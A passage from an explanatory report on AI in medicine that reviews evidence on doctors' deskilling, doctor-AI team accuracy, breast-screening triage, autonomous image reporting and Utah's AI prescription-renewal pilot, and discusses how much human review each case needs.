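Mori also worked on a larger study that found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 mm across.

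| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the AI differed from its earlier rate by more than chance could explain. But for the experienced endoscopists, the margin of error extends from about 23%, which would be a fall, to about 31%, which would be a rise, so the study doesn't rule out a meaningful loss.

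The two studies may not conflict. When researchers measured their unaided performance, the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the tool is gone, which would fit Osmani's idea of a change in habits. But this would not help a hospital that plans to keep its tool, because in an occasional computer failure its doctors would have to work without AI while still using it on other days, as the Polish endoscopists did.

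The studies also used different measures. The Norwegian study did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm. In the Polish study, the number of advanced adenomas found held steady, which suggests that the endoscopists were mainly missing small growths. If so, the Norwegian study would not have recorded a similar decline. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may have largely ignored it and never come to rely on it.

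Pedersen and colleagues also mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after the tool arrived. But endoscopists may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. Together, the colonoscopy studies make it plausible that doctors look less carefully without a tool they are used to, but they don't show that experienced doctors permanently lose that skill.

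### Trainees who never learn without AI

Trainees who have always had AI draw a box around adenomas may never learn to recognise them, whereas an experienced endoscopist who has become careless still knows what one looks like. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, two Israeli gastroenterologists who also wrote to the journal about the Polish study, worry that endoscopists will look for the AI's marks instead of for polyps, and that trainees won't develop the search patterns of the best endoscopists. The Polish study included no trainees, so it can't confirm the concern about them.

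The less experienced Norwegians are the closest thing to a test. Most had already done enough colonoscopies to have some skill of their own. They found considerably more polyps while they had the AI, but afterwards their rate was not clearly higher than at the start. This suggests the tool helped them without teaching them much, although some did so few colonoscopies in the last phase (one did only 14) that the study could have missed a modest lasting gain.

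Beginners may also be bad at learning from AI explanations. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. Students who can't yet tell correct explanations from misleading ones have little to gain from an AI tutor that is sometimes wrong, at least in the short run.

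Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, is not alarmed that AI might erode doctors' skills. He told Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, that he once had the same fear about colleagues who learned to operate through small incisions or with robots, because they wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. But over 15 or 20 years, the technology improved enough that surgeons could deal with many of those complications without opening it.

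Doctors can safely give up a skill if the tool that replaces it rarely fails or if its failures are obvious. Medicine has let skills lapse without regret, and AI tools are improving quickly. But a skill that doctors need in order to notice the tool's failures is harder to give up. A surgeon whose patient starts to bleed knows there is a problem and can call for someone who has the old skill, whereas most participants in the heart-sound experiment didn't know their tool had failed.

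### What hospitals are trying

Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that some hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. Banner Health, a US hospital system, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees, and its head of academic programmes warns that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills, according to Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*. Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, told Tanner that part of his job is now to work out which skills doctors need to keep. He said that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable".

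The most specific proposal is regular practice with the AI switched off. Levartovsky and Kopylov want this for trainees, together with structured tests of competence. Van de Sande and colleagues want it for everyone, and want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately, so that good results with the tool can't hide a decline without it.

The Polish study suggests that regular practice without AI may not preserve doctors' skill. Its endoscopists did 47% of their colonoscopies with the AI off, and detection fell in those colonoscopies. If AI caused the fall, working without it on alternate days wasn't enough to prevent it. One likely reason is that endoscopists who miss a growth on an AI-off day usually never find out, so they can't learn from the mistake.

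To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, a hospital's audit would need roughly 800 colonoscopies without AI in each period. A large department could manage that, but few individual endoscopists could. Switching the tool off for that many patients would also be hard to justify if it does find more adenomas.

Recorded cases would avoid some of these problems. A hospital could show its endoscopists videos of past colonoscopies with known growths and no AI marks, then tell them straight afterwards what they missed. It could do the same with X-rays for radiologists and heart sounds for medical students. This would measure unaided skill without withholding the tool from any patient. The hospital could also give some doctors the sessions a year before the others to see whether the sessions make a difference. People concentrate harder when they know they are being tested, so the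 scores would show what the doctors can still do but probably overstate how well they do in routine work.

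## Does a doctor working with AI do better than AI alone?

A doctor who has kept their skills and pays close attention can still make a good tool's results worse. As with the refill requests, review improves accuracy only if the doctor corrects more wrong answers than they introduce.

Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. A doctor reviews all 100, fixes four of the ten errors and overturns six of the right answers. The number of correct cases falls to 88. The table shows three changes that would reverse the result.

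| | Errors fixed | Right answers overturned | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor in the example | 4 of 10 | 6 of 90 | 88 |
| A doctor who spots more errors | 7 of 10 | 6 of 90 | 91 |
| A doctor who overrules the AI less often | 3 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 91 |
| The first doctor with a weaker AI, right in 70 cases | 12 of 30 | 5 of 70 | 77 |

The first doctor's habits result in two fewer correct answers with the better AI and seven more with the weaker one. This fits the meta-analysis of 106 experiments that Emanuel's group relies on. Medical Economics reports that, in that analysis, pairing a human with AI improved results when the human was better than the AI.

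The first doctor has to get better at telling which of the AI's answers are wrong. Telling them to be more sceptical wouldn't help. If they overruled the better AI 50% more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, they would fix six errors but spoil nine right answers, leaving 87 right.

A doctor who could tell when the AI was wrong would add a lot. Suppose the doctor alone is right in 80% of cases and the AI in 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases, both are right in 72, only the AI in 18, only the doctor in eight, and neither in two. A doctor who always knew which answer to believe would get 98 right. One who kept their own answer in half of the disagreements, regardless of who was right, would get 85. To beat the AI's 90, the doctor would have to be more than 2.25 times as likely to keep their own answer in a disagreement when it was right as when it was wrong.

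### Two trials with the same six cases

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use ChatGPT (GPT-4) as well as their usual resources. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and next steps. ChatGPT alone scored 92%. The median score was 76% for doctors who could use it and 74% for those who couldn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

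The doctors could have done better by copying a ChatGPT answer that scored 92%, but many may never have seen one that good. The researchers had refined their instructions to ChatGPT beforehand, while the doctors typed whatever they liked. Of the 25 doctors with access, 16 had never used ChatGPT, had used it only once, or used it less than once a month. The trial therefore shows that access to a good model isn't enough, but it doesn't show that doctors rejected good advice. The model's own score came from only three attempts at each case, and its lead over doctors without it could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

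Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), used the same cases and scoring with 70 other doctors but changed how doctor and AI worked together. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case, set out where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, criticise each diagnosis and invite discussion. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they saw the AI's answer after giving their own, and 85% when they saw the AI's answer first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not clearly different from either group with AI.

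Better design removed most of the gap that Goh and colleagues had found, but doctors using the AI still did not outperform the AI alone. After the AI's second opinion, doctors improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case again. These counts measure how much doctors improved after seeing the AI's opinion, not whether they improved on the AI's own answers. Doctors working with the AI were not detectably more accurate than the AI alone, and they spent more than ten minutes on each case.

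Everett and colleagues also found that the AI's second opinion wasn't fully independent. Doctors in that group pasted in their own answers along with the case, and the AI was told to ignore them when forming its view. Yet in 48% of sampled cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. A doctor who took this agreement as confirmation would partly be relying on their own opinion. A clinic could avoid the problem by sending the AI the case without the doctor's view.

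### Teams that beat the doctor but not the AI

Liu and colleagues' 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which covered many tasks, similarly found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone, according to Medical Economics. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that AI generally improved clinicians' performance in those studies, but teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

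These findings are compatible with the more positive ones in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, where most of 140 studies reported benefits for human-AI teams. A team can do better than the doctor alone and still do worse than the AI alone. A hospital needs to compare the team with the doctor alone when deciding whether to buy a tool, and with the AI alone when deciding whether to keep the doctor's review.

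The 52-study review also found that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed work to the other. In sign-off, the AI usually hands its work to the clinician in this way.

Some studies have found that people and AI diagnose more accurately together than either does alone. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which people and AI made systematically different errors, so each could correct for the other's. *Human-AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* summarises a 2025 paper by Lam and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health*, which reports that doctors' input improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases. But the first study combined judgments from a group and used only written cases, whereas in a clinic one doctor usually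 decides whether to overrule the AI.

### Seventy-six emergency patients

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) is the strongest recent comparison on real records. The researchers gave two senior doctors and OpenAI's o1 model the text of 76 patients' records from a Boston emergency department, as each record stood at three points. The doctors and the model listed possible diagnoses, and two other doctors judged the lists without being able to tell which came from the AI. The table shows how often each list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

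| Point in the visit | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right for nine more patients than the better of the two doctors. By admission, when the record held more information, its lead over that doctor had fallen to two patients. Medical Brief's *AI beats doctors in Harvard emergency triage diagnosis trial* describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who was getting worse. The doctors thought the anticoagulants were failing, but the AI correctly identified the cause as lupus, an immune disease that can inflame the lungs, from the patient's history.

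The emergency comparison had no group of doctors working with o1, so it can't show whether a doctor would have improved on the model. The model was wrong about 25 patients at triage. A good team could easily have beaten it if the doctor was right about many of them, but adding a doctor would have helped much less if doctors struggled with the same patients.

The study also doesn't show that o1 could have run the department. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time or manage patients. Brodeur and colleagues make much the same point. Emergency staff often have to decide who can wait and who can go home before they know the diagnosis. In a separate test on teaching cases, an earlier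 version of the model was not significantly better than doctors at listing the diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss. Both the model and the doctors worked from text, so neither could see how distressed a patient was.

The paper's widest gap was on five written cases about treatment and next steps. The earlier o1 version scored 89%, doctors with GPT-4 scored 41%, and doctors with conventional resources scored 34%. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd argues that the 55-point gap between o1 and doctors with conventional resources can't be cleanly attributed to the model being better. A scoring scheme that gives points for each correct item may favour a model that lists everything over a doctor who lists only what they would do. GPT-4 alone scored 42% on these cases, so adding a doctor made almost no difference to its score.

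### How teams lose accuracy

Doctors can defer to the AI when it is wrong, as many did in the experiments on automation bias. They can also overrule it when it is right, or not use it at all.

The Kenyan trial that Ranji cites is evidence of the second problem. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), studied clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. A tool called AI Consult ran in the background, using GPT-4o to check what the officers typed, and showed a red alert for anything it classified as wrong or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and considered about 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought their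 choice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

Algorithm aversion could explain some of this. The officers may also have had reasons that the panel couldn't see, such as a patient who couldn't pay for a test. An officer in a hurry might accept the easy part of a recommendation and skip the rest, even if they trusted it.

Clinicians also accept some harmful advice from AI. In a related safety study, *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support* (2026), reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 patient encounters, and 67 such recommendations ended up in the clinicians' final notes. But the tool also prompted clinicians to remove all the risk from their original notes in 118 encounters, so it may well have done more good than harm.

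A British trial of an AI stethoscope gives unusually clear evidence on the third problem. The device records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical activity, which algorithms check for heart failure, atrial fibrillation and valve disease. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomised 205 general practices to receive the stethoscopes or carry on as usual. After a year, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses was 6% lower in practices with the device. That difference could be due to chance, but a rise of more than about 2% was unlikely.

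Staff did 12,725 examinations with the stethoscope in practices with about 702,000 registered patients, so fewer than 2% of patients could have been examined. Even if an examination more than doubled a patient's chance of a heart failure diagnosis, total heart failure diagnoses would have risen by only about 2.4%, assuming the examined patients were otherwise typical. In Imperial Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries*, Mihir Kelshiker said some practices used the device less over time because it added steps and didn't connect well with their record systems.

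The researchers did find that patients examined with the device were 2.3 times as likely to receive a heart failure diagnosis as similar patients in the other practices. Thomas Lumley, a statistician, warns in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that this comparison is no longer randomised. Doctors chose whom to examine, and may have picked people they already suspected of having heart disease. The analysis also covered only about half of the examined patients, because the researchers couldn't link the others to their records.

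The stethoscope trial fits best with the view that hospitals and makers should bear more of the burden, because a tool that slows doctors down will do little for patients, however accurate it is. The trial doesn't support autonomous use, since someone still has to hold the device to the patient's chest.

### What happened with real patients

The Kenyan trial covered 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose clinical officer had AI Consult and 2.0% of those whose officer didn't. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the true effect could be anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, though a small one is possible. Some patients probably benefited. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped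 her catch a child's condition that she "would have missed on any other day".

The trial had no AI-only group, so it gives little support to autonomous use. It gives more support to critics of sign-off, because clinicians who were free to accept or reject the AI's recommendations did not judge them reliably.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study from Nigeria, supports those critics more directly. Health workers at two clinics wrote a care plan for each of 660 patient visits, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A doctor separately examined and treated the same patients, and later compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plans closer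 to the doctor's.

The model also seemed poorly suited to acting alone. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the doctor's as towards it. The health workers had less training than doctors. A better-trained reviewer might filter the advice better, but the study gives no reason to assume so. Newer models would probably give better advice.

Abaluck and colleagues also found that academic doctors who saw only the written notes rated the AI-assisted plans more favourably, while the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. This difference affects how to read nearly all of this research. A language model can make a plan more complete and consistent with the notes, but a reviewer who has only the notes can't tell whether they describe the patient correctly.

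The study that most favours AI acting alone in ordinary care is *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025). It reviewed past virtual urgent care visits in Los Angeles, where an AI questioned patients by chat before they saw a doctor. The AI and the doctor agreed in 56.8% of 461 visits, according to UCSF's *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality*, and reviewers often rated the AI's recommendations higher than the doctor's decisions. But the study was not randomised, and Caroline Goldzweig, one of its senior authors, told ConsultantLive in *Cedars-Sinai study finds AI tool could improve care* that nobody knew whether the doctors had scrolled down far enough to see the AI's advice on treatment.

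### Finding the facts and carrying out the care

In a written case, someone has already collected the facts. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that researchers have not yet measured how language models handle a patient who is frightened and "only half able to say what is wrong".

Missing facts explain only part of the poor results in Nigeria. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms the doctor had recorded, its feedback improved but still closed little of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctor's. The model presumably also needed information the doctor hadn't written down, or needed to weigh the facts differently.

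AI systems are getting better at collecting facts themselves. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AI co-clinician beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* describes a system that talked to actors by video, corrected one's inhaler technique and guided others through a shoulder examination. The system still did worse than experienced doctors across 120 simulated visits.

AMIE, Google's conversational system, has also been tested on real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), it interviewed 100 people by text before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. A doctor watched every chat and never had to stop one. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. Assessors who didn't know which plans came from AMIE rated its diagnoses and plans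 about as highly overall as those of the clinic's doctors, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value for money.

The doctors had received AMIE's summary before the visit, so the study came close to comparing AI alone with a doctor helped by AI. The doctors added little to the diagnosis that the assessors could detect, which supports the case for letting AI do more by itself, but they did add something to the plan, as defenders of the doctor's role would expect. The patients were easier than average, though, because the clinic had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded anyone who had a mental health complaint or couldn't use a computer for the chat.

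None of these studies tested AI carrying out a whole course of care alone. A medically correct plan can still fail. An AI that read Anna's symptoms correctly might book her a CT scan for the same afternoon, the preferred timing in the English pathway, but she would miss it if nobody had asked who could sit with her husband.

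## Which cases can safely get less human review?

Most clinical tasks are smaller than a whole course of care, and for these a hospital can match the amount of checking to the risk. Two people can check some cases, one person can check others, and perhaps nobody needs to check the safest. The hospital first has to identify the safe cases, and the best evidence that software can help comes from breast screening.

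### One radiologist or two

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether software could pick out the women who need only one. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes it as the first randomised trial to build AI software into a mammography screening programme. The AI group's mammograms went through four steps:

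1. Software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 or more, they also saw marks on suspicious areas.
4. The radiologists, not the software, decided which women to call back for more tests.

About 90% of these mammograms went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. For every 100 women, radiologists therefore did about 110 readings instead of 200, or 45% fewer. The measured reduction in the trial's interim report was 44%.

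*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women. The detection rates in the table come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
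| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists working with the AI found more cancers and raised no more false alarms. The AI group also had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, but that difference was not statistically significant, and the data were consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand that they needed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly did.

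The rise in sensitivity probably overstates the benefit to patients. With about 53,000 women in each group, these rates mean that screening with AI found roughly 75 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Two random groups this large should have started with about the same number of cancers, so apart from chance, most of the extra ones would have turned up at a later screening or never caused trouble. Finding a cancer earlier may save a woman's life, but treating one that would never have caused trouble only does harm.

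A radiologist still read every scan in MASAI, so the trial supports dropping the second reader for about nine women in ten, but it doesn't show that a programme could drop both. It also tested the AI's sorting and its marks on the scans together, so a single reader without the marks might do worse.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI by itself found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, with a margin of error from 93% to 104%. But two radiologists also read each of those mammograms, so the study didn't show how well a screening programme would work without them.

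### Eye photographs and normal chest X-rays

Some systems already give results that no clinician checks. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first system to screen for diabetic retinopathy without a clinician interpreting the photographs of the eye. Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, but it usually develops over years and doctors can treat it. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software refers the patient to an eye specialist, recommends another test in 12 months or prompts staff to retake the photographs.

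Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the system, had tested it with colleagues in primary care clinics in 2017. It detected the disease in 173 of the 198 people who had more than a mild form, or about 87%, and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. A missed patient usually has time for another test. If a second test a year later missed 13% of cases independently of the first, the two together would miss under 2%. The real figure is probably higher, because the software may miss the same faint signs twice and some patients won't come back.

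In Europe, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained approval in 2022 for software that writes the final report on chest X-rays it confidently classes as normal. Radiologists read the rest. Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, estimated what this kind of reporting would do at Danish hospitals, using 1,529 past X-rays:

| | AI would report as normal | AI would leave to a radiologist |
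|---|---|---|
| Normal X-ray | 120 | 309 |
| Abnormal X-ray | 10 | 1,090 |

The AI caught 99% of the abnormal films, while the radiologists had originally noted an abnormality in only 72% of them. Yet ten of the 130 films that the AI would have signed off, or one in 13, were abnormal. That share is high because nearly three-quarters of the patients had something wrong on their X-ray. If only 100 films in 1,000 were abnormal, software with the same error rates would sign off about 253, only one of them abnormal. Autonomous reporting therefore suits a clinic with mostly healthy patients much better than it suits hospitals like the Danish ones. It would also save the clinic more work, because the software could sign off about 25% of its films, compared with 8% at the Danish hospitals.

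### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing a similar reduction in review for prescriptions. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask an AI system from Doctronic to renew a prescription. The state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) limits the system to 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of 192 listed drugs. The system can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

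The patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription database, and asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. It passes uncertain cases to a doctor, and the patient or pharmacist can also ask for one. The amount of review by doctors decreases over three phases.

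| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The pilot was still in phase one after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The results published so far cover the first five months, when a doctor reviewed every renewal. For every 100 requests, they come to roughly this:

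| | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 66 | 6 (doctor wanted more information) |
| AI passed the request to a doctor | 19 | 9 (doctor thought the AI too cautious) |

Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. The state also reports 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it. The second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fairer test would also send a second doctor some of the renewals that the first had approved.

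The State of Utah reports in *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the medical board, that the reviewing doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but the doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each request on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI hadn't asked about something important, two doctors could agree and both be wrong. The state has started an independent evaluation.

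In *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Office reported no serious safety incidents after about three months of the pilot. Doctronic, in its own analyses, rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at most. But outside testers found weaknesses when they deliberately tried to misuse the system, and the Office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot helped patients.

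Checking a few hundred patients isn't enough to rule out rare dangers. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 80. If they found none among 1,250 patients, it could be as high as one in 400.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, because the dose may need changing or the drug may have stopped working. The state refused because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That was a good reason to let phase one continue, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to the later phases. The editorial *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* accepts supervised use in some settings but argues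 that current evidence doesn't justify autonomous prescribing. Utah's results so far aren't enough to settle that disagreement.

### What the pharmacy record leaves out

The strongest objection to the pilot is that its checks confirm that a doctor once prescribed a drug, but not that the patient should still be taking it. Suppose Anna helps her husband ask the system for more apixaban. His doctors stopped it after his bleed, but the old bottle is still in the cupboard and the prescription may still look active in the database. He would pass the identity check, the photograph check and the database search.

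The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) accepts that pharmacy data can miss a stopped drug, a pregnancy or a worrying blood test result, and that such gaps matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats. But it points out that ordinary renewals often rest on little information too. Busy clinics approve many without much individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill using the pharmacy's own record. The Office also cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement for full records could shut out some of the people the pilot might help most.

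It therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their full record or have a free video visit. It also proposed stricter rules for some drugs. Flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, would come off the list. Before renewing apixaban, the system would have to ask about bleeding, symptoms of a bleed in the brain, new painkillers and recent procedures, and send the case to a doctor if any answer was yes. Patients on apixaban would also need up-to-date blood tests and a visit to a doctor after about 90 days.

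These rules are sensible, but they weaken part of the Office's defence of the pilot. In its memorandum, the Office argues that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. If apixaban needs up-to-date blood tests before each renewal, the original list was less cautious than the Office suggested.

A renewal may also go unnoticed by everyone who knows the patient. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic doesn't alert the patient's usual doctor, although the renewal appears in the national database. If Anna's husband renewed his apixaban through Doctronic, his cardiologist might find out only by checking the database.

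### What makes less review defensible

The eye test has most of the features that justify skipping a clinician's check. It has one narrow task, and researchers have measured how often it is wrong. It rejects photographs too poor to judge, so its inputs are reasonably complete. A missed case usually does no lasting harm before the next test, and patients with a positive result can be referred to a specialist.

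A low error rate alone doesn't make it safe to reduce human review, because harm also depends on whether someone catches the errors in time. Suppose a prescription renewal system makes a mistake in 1% of cases, but patients and pharmacists catch nine in ten of those mistakes before they do harm. It would harm one patient in 1,000. A scan reader that makes a mistake in only 0.2% of cases would harm two in 1,000 if nobody caught its mistakes in time. The more accurate system would harm twice as many patients, without accounting for how serious each injury is.

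The type of task can also be a poor guide to risk. A first prescription can be less risky than a renewal. A wrong acne cream, for example, is usually much easier to put right than a wrongly renewed anticoagulant. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes another Utah pilot, in which the system prescribes only creams and other skin treatments for acne that isn't severe, choosing from treatments that people approved in advance. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews each one within a day for the next 500, and later reviews a weekly sample.

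A measured error rate applies only while the system and its use stay the same. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more renewals, since doctors thought some of its referrals were too cautious. His co-founder hopes to add injectable drugs later. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warns of this kind of "scope creep", in which a tool changes after approval without the same scrutiny again (TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). After either change, the 91% agreement rate would no longer describe the system patients were using, and the company should have to return to closer review.

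### A refill, a head scan and a discharge summary

These tests give different results for three outputs a doctor might now be asked to approve: a reply granting the 34-year-old woman's lisinopril refill, a head scan on which software has flagged no bleeding, and the draft summary that Anna's husband will take home from hospital.

| | Lisinopril refill | Unflagged head scan | Discharge summary |
|---|---|---|---|
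| Is the task narrow? | Yes | Only the search for bleeding | No |
| Are the error rates known? | Partly, from reviewed cases | For bleeding, but not for everything else | They depend on what counts as an error |
| Can someone undo the harm? | Usually, but not always in pregnancy | Often not | Sometimes |
| Is there a later chance to catch a mistake? | Yes, at the pharmacy or the next refill | Perhaps, if symptoms get worse | Little, if the next doctor relies on the summary |
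| Are the inputs complete? | Only if someone asks the patient | The image may be, the history often isn't | Often not |
| Is there a route to a doctor? | Easy to provide | Yes, if the hospital keeps a radiologist available | Yes, before the patient goes home |

The refill could be issued without a doctor's approval, but only if the system first asks about pregnancy, which her record may not show. Utah's pilot for psychiatric refills sends pregnant patients to a clinician, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The same refill request can therefore be safe to automate in a system that checks for pregnancy and unsafe in one that doesn't.

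A radiologist should still read the head scans that software doesn't flag. Suppose the software catches 95% of bleeds and correctly clears 95% of scans without one, and 100 of 1,000 scans show a bleed. It would leave 860 scans unflagged, five of them with a bleed. At ten minutes a scan, a radiologist would spend nearly 29 hours reading for each bleed found. But a missed bleed can kill within hours, and the radiologist can also find a stroke, a tumour or a fracture that the software wasn't built to detect. The software can reasonably set the order in which the radiologist reads the scans, as in LungIMPACT.

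Discharge summaries need a doctor's attention most, although much of their content is routine. Software could probably fill in admission dates and test results with only spot checks. The doctor's time is better spent on what changed and what happens next, such as who will decide whether a patient should restart apixaban. A hospital could require the doctor to write those parts without an AI draft, so that the summary can't go out before someone has thought about them.

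### Who decides that a case is low-risk?

In several of these arrangements, the software being checked also determines how much checking it gets. If Transpara misses a tumour, it gives the mammogram a low score. One radiologist then reads it instead of two, probably without any marks to help. The same weakness causes both the mistake and the lighter review. In Utah, the system that takes the patient's history also determines whether that history is worrying enough to need a doctor.

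This is a serious objection to letting AI decide which cases skip human review, and it holds even if the AI is accurate on average. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that Transpara correctly classifies most cancers found at screening but only about half of those that appear between screenings. Radiologists had missed those too, so catching half of them would be a gain. But a low score is much less reliable for ruling out the cancers that are hardest to see.

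MASAI partly addresses the objection by counting cancers diagnosed between screenings, which come to light regardless of the software's score. However, this required following nearly 106,000 women for about two years each, and the margin of error was still wide. Few hospitals could run a study this large for every tool.

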